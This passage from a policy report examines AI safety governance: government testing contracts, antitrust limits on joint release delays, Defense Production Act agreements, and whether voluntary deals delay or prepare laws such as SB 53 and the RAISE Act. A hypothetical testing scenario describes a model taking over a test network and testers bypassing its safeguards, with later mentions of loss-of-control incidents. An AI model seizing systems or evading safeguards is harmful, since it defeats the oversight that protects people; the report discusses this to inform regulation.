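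Other developers could sign the same terms and lease similar sites, but signing later would not get them easier tests. A signatory could ask CAISI to shorten a delay in releasing a model if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one, because holding back the signatory's model might achieve little. The signatory would still have to report incidents and protect its model weights.

### What happens when a model fails

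Suppose a developer gives CAISI a finished model on day 1 and plans to release it on day 31. Without its safeguards, the model takes over the test network in four of 30 attempts. By day 14, testers have also found a reliable way around the safeguards.

| Stage | Under a pledge to allow testing | Under the model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15: CAISI reports the result | The developer decides what to do | The director delays release by 30 days, to day 61, and can extend the delay once, to day 91; only a judge can extend it further |
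| The developer disagrees | It can ignore the result | The expert panel decides within ten days |
| The developer builds a better safeguard | It may release the model without another test | CAISI tests again, the model passes, and the developer releases it on day 43 |
| The developer releases on day 31 without a fix | Officials can complain or look for another power to use | The developer owes $4 million a day, loses its next power connection and faces a court order |
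| The public learns of the result | Only if someone discloses it | CAISI publishes a summary at release |

A careful developer might behave the same way under either arrangement and lose 12 days. The contract makes the biggest difference if the developer is under pressure from a rival or its managers don't believe the test. It also protects the developer from an open-ended shutdown under the lease, although the government could still use its other powers in an emergency.

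### When joint limits break antitrust law

Developers would find it easier to accept delays if their rivals accepted them too. But if they agreed to release fewer models or release them later, a court could see that as an agreement to limit supply. Under American antitrust law, people harmed by an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses. Subscribers have already sued four AI companies over an alleged pact to slow down, and the carmakers' emissions deal was investigated in 2019.

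A safety motive alone does not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court ruled that Congress had chosen competition, and that a group of competitors could not reject it because they thought it unsafe. Encouragement from officials doesn't give companies immunity either. Oil companies tried that defence in a price-fixing case and lost at the Supreme Court in 1940.

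This suspicion is reasonable, since an industry can also use cooperation to avoid safety work. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. AI developers that set shared standards could similarly choose ones that none of them would find difficult to meet.

Developers face less antitrust risk if each signs a separate contract with the government, especially if officials write the tests and companies don't share release dates or prices. Agreements on how to test models or report incidents also carry less risk than agreements on when to release them, because courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards against any harm to competition. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but its answer does not prevent private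 lawsuits.

### Protected agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. The act, passed in 1950, is best known for letting the president direct companies to fill government orders first. Section 708 lets the government bring competitors together to make voluntary agreements that help national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. CFIUS gets its powers from another section of the act.

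The president, or an official acting for the president, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Officials then develop the agreement with the companies at meetings that the government runs and records. The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, must find that an agreement that restricts competition less could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts for up to five years, and the government can renew it.

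A company that follows the agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, except for anything it did in order to violate antitrust law. In some emergencies, the act also protects a company that broke a private contract because it was carrying out the agreement.

The government has used these agreements to secure shipping for the military and, in 2020, to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025, the Energy Department began using them for nuclear fuel. Those agreements mostly helped companies increase supply. An AI agreement could similarly help developers do more defensive work, such as sharing discovered vulnerabilities or running joint tests. The regular meetings on shared standards that the 2026 accord calls for would be an obvious activity to include. A joint delay to new models would be harder to justify, because the attorney general would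 have to explain why separate testing contracts could not achieve the same result.

Section 708 also wouldn't force a rival to join or make a developer keep its promises, because it protects companies that cooperate without punishing those that stop. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under a different part of the act that required developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump later revoked it. A government that wanted binding limits on several developers could use a protected agreement to coordinate them and a separate contract with each one to enforce that developer's promises.

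## Do voluntary deals delay legislation or prepare it?

Voluntary promises have helped prepare AI legislation on at least one duty. Companies came up with the idea of publishing safety frameworks, promised governments in Seoul that they would do so, and are now required to under California law. The evidence that deals delay legislation is weaker but still hard to dismiss. OpenAI asked for voluntary arrangements in place of state laws, and the Speaker of the House pointed to the 2026 accord instead of describing a bill. But Congress was already deadlocked when the companies signed it.

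### The argument for each answer

A company that signs a voluntary deal to avoid a law wants the deal to delay legislation. After an alarming incident, legislators come under pressure to act. A signed agreement gives them a reason to wait, and a bill's sponsors then have to explain why a promise isn't enough before anyone knows whether the companies will keep it. Meanwhile, the companies decide what counts as good practice. Europe's carmakers had their voluntary target for eleven years before a regulation replaced it. In AI, a delay of even two years could leave several generations of models without binding rules.

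The opposite argument is that voluntary deals prepare legislation by teaching legislators what they don't yet know. In 2023, few legislators could have written a sensible definition of a safety framework or estimated what it would cost to produce one. A deal lets companies try a requirement before it is written into law, which shows legislators whether it works and where the wording fails. Companies that already comply also have less reason to oppose a law, and may support one that binds competitors who never signed. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, took roughly this view on the day of the accord. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he saw the White House meeting as "getting the process started" and thought that state legislatures could learn from the rules companies were willing to impose on themselves.

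### How safety frameworks became law

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. In May 2024, the Seoul signatories promised governments that they would each publish one.

California's legislature tried to go much further that year. Its bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which kept the safety plan and dropped most of the rest.

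SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model or use it widely inside the company. They must publish and justify any important change to the framework within 30 days. In the act's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. These findings are direct evidence that a voluntary practice prepared the law.

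SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model. No such deadline applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing the act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, brought the act close to SB 53, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

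| Stage | What a developer does | Who can penalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies, from September 2023 | Publishes a framework if it wants to | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Promises governments that it will publish one | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, from August 2025 | Writes a framework for the regulator, if it signs the code | European Commission, for breaking the act |
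| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | Must publish a framework and follow it | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Must publish a framework and follow it | State attorney general |

Both states' laws impose duties that the leading developers had largely accepted already. Neither state adopted the most demanding promise made in Seoul, to stop work on an unsafe model. The voluntary deals may therefore have limited these laws as well as prepared the way for them, by making disclosure look like the reasonable compromise. The deals are unlikely to be the only reason the laws were limited, since both governors also had to consider the industry's importance to their states' economies.

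### Europe's code of practice

The European Union wrote its AI Act before companies announced the Seoul commitments, so the act could not have copied them. EU governments gave it their final approval on May 21, 2024, the same day as the announcement. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but it leaves out most of the practical detail.

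The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and by then they could read the frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 Seoul summit. A company that signs the code can use it to show compliance with the act, while one that refuses has the same legal duties and must satisfy the regulator another way.

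Signatories to the code's safety chapter write a framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. They must publish a summary only if necessary to deal with the risks, so outsiders may learn less than they do in California. But signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is close to the Seoul promise that California and New York left out.

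OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the act. Although the code is voluntary, the act's rules on general-purpose models still apply to companies that refuse to sign it or later withdraw, whereas a company could escape a White House pledge by withdrawing. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break those rules up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

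### Asking for a deal in place of state laws

OpenAI's requests to governments in 2025 are some of the best evidence that voluntary deals delay legislation. That March, in response to a White House call for ideas, the company proposed a voluntary partnership between AI developers and the federal government. Participating companies would work with federal officials on national security risks and in return get relief from state laws on frontier models. OpenAI complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. Its plan would have replaced binding state rules with a voluntary federal arrangement.

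OpenAI tried something similar in California in August 2025, while legislators were considering SB 53. It asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a testing agreement with one such agency, CAISI. The state mostly refused, and SB 53 lets developers follow a comparable federal standard instead of California's only for incident reporting.

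Congress has not agreed to pre-emption either. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Another attempt failed later that year. Trump then signed the December 2025 executive order. According to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, the order told federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal funds, including broadband money. A month later, a White House official gave House members few details of the national standard that was supposed to replace the state laws.

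The order was meant to reduce the threat of state legislation before any federal law was ready, but it seems to have had little effect on legislators. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and by June 2026 Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill too, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted.

### Did the accord stop the Senate's safety bill?

On September 29, 2026, the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made several voluntary practices compulsory. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report a safety incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national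 security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, ignored the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and was too hasty for a country competing with China. In Roll Call's account, Cruz did not mention the accord.

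The timing also makes the accord an unlikely cause. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported on September 16 that the chance of a law before the November elections was essentially gone. Cruz had been negotiating a separate safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks were at a standstill. Cruz was already suspicious of regulation. At an earlier hearing, he had called government guidance on AI "something out of Orwell", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

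The failed request is a poor test of the delay argument. A major new regulation would rarely get every senator's consent, with or without a White House deal, and the Senate never voted on this one.

The evidence from the House is less clear. After the White House meeting, Speaker Mike Johnson promoted the industry's statement of principles and its layers of review instead of saying what a law should contain, as one would expect if voluntary deals delay legislation. But he had other reasons to wait. Duball reported that Johnson believed that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force and that consensus was elusive.

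An earlier voluntary arrangement may have been more disruptive. When Trump issued the June order on voluntary reviews of new models, Semafor's reporters called it "another wrench in the works" for legislators trying to reach an agreement. Asked about the way forward, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said he wanted a few days "to put everything together again". But the reporters made their judgement within days of the order, and two House members from different parties introduced a major safety bill seven weeks later.

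### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

That bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.

Much of the bill builds on California's SB 53. The text published by Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill goes further in other places. SB 53 largely lets companies decide how demanding their frameworks are, whereas the bill would give the under secretary 180 days to write rules on minimum requirements, according to a section-by-section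 summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026). The under secretary would also license the organisations that audit developers, which would fill the biggest gap in the accord.

The FRONTIER Act may also close the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed. SB 53, the California law, requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control as a critical incident without mentioning injury.

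Pre-emption has been the hardest part to settle. According to ArcaMax, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. The sponsors narrowed the pre-emption provision after seven weeks of consultation. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

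None of the main proposals had become law by early December:

| Proposal | Main contents | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Published frameworks, licensed auditors, incident reports | Pending in committee |
| Warner's bill (Senate) | Safety board, 45 days' access before release | Cruz blocked it; Warner still pursuing it |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, override of state laws | No bipartisan agreement by late September |
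| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer (House) | A broad safety law | Outline released November 19 |

The bill-tracking site LegiScan shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Warner promised to keep pushing an AI safety bill after the elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The newest proposal has sponsors from both parties, but Sara Jacobs's office announced it as an outline, not a finished bill (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).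 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their own bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### What the companies and their critics want

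The Trump administration prefers self-regulation. When asked on September 29 why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The accord also lets the president take credit for acting on AI safety without giving new powers to an agency or a future president.

Bolt (2026), writing in a conservative outlet, reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Trump's adviser David Sacks argues companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Sacks called the law proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture" because it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and startups can't. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in startups. His point about costs is reasonable, but it applies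 less to bills like the FRONTIER Act, whose main duties fall on the largest developers.

Amodei published that proposal on November 30. It includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, government evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by six weeks, so Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. But the delay did not bind Anthropic's competitors, as a law would. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in legislation as well as a safety argument for it. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards.

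Anthropic also opposes replacing state safety laws with a federal one unless it is at least as strong, according to Gao's Chinese-language survey of the industry's positions, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026).

OpenAI wants a single national standard that replaces state laws. By August 2026, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, was suggesting that California, New York, Illinois and other states pass similar laws that Congress could then adopt for the whole country. This is a version of the preparation argument and a large change from 2025, when OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. A uniform rule would be cheaper for OpenAI to follow, and a federal law based on existing state laws would add little to what it already has to do.

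On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further and called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass people. They warned that even a well-behaved AI that is "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Brockman has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that wants a national standard and chose the RAISE Act's sponsor as its first target.

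Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Under his proposal, Congress would separately update laws on issues such as child safety and copyright. The new body would make the audits more credible but leave them voluntary, and it would let Google help shape the system that checks its models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

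Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly opposed early restrictions on open-weight models. They argue that such models increase competition and help people defend computer systems, and that strict rules would leave the market to a few closed developers. Nvidia sells chips to both open and closed developers, so it gains from having more of them. But Microsoft doesn't have a single position on regulation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI business, said around the end of November that "there is no path forward without regulation".

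Critics of self-regulation want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics", Duball reported. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supports mandatory testing and planned a liability bill. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Pascal has no AI product to protect, but academics don't bear the costs of the rules they recommend. The two senators may gain politically from confronting an unpopular industry.

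### Evidence that would separate the two answers

If deals prepare legislation, later laws should reuse their contents, correct their faults and cover companies that never signed. SB 53 did all three for safety frameworks, 16 months after the Seoul commitments. If deals delay legislation, opponents of a bill should cite them, and legislatures should be less active after a signing than they would have been without it. Johnson's comments partly fit the prediction about opponents. The prediction about legislatures is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done in the autumn of 2026 without the accord, and Congress had not passed a frontier safety law before the accord either.

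The companies' lobbying is evidence of what they expect a deal to achieve. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked for its voluntary agreements to count as compliance. The same kind of deal can therefore make one signatory more willing to accept a law and give another an argument against it.

To prepare legislation, a deal also has to be visible to legislators. California's legislators could read the companies' frameworks and see what was missing. They could not have learned much from the federal review framework or CAISI's testing agreements, whose full terms are not public. The accord's audits will help Congress write auditing rules only if members can find out what the auditors examined, what they found and whether companies fixed it. Companies don't have to publish any of that to meet the December deadlines.

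The new Congress will be a better test of the accord's effect on legislation than the blocked Senate bill, because the accord's first deadlines fall just as legislators begin rewriting their expired bills. The accord will have helped sponsors if they use the companies' experience to define an independent auditor. But it could delay a law much longer than it has so far if opponents argue that Congress should wait for the audits, which have no deadline.
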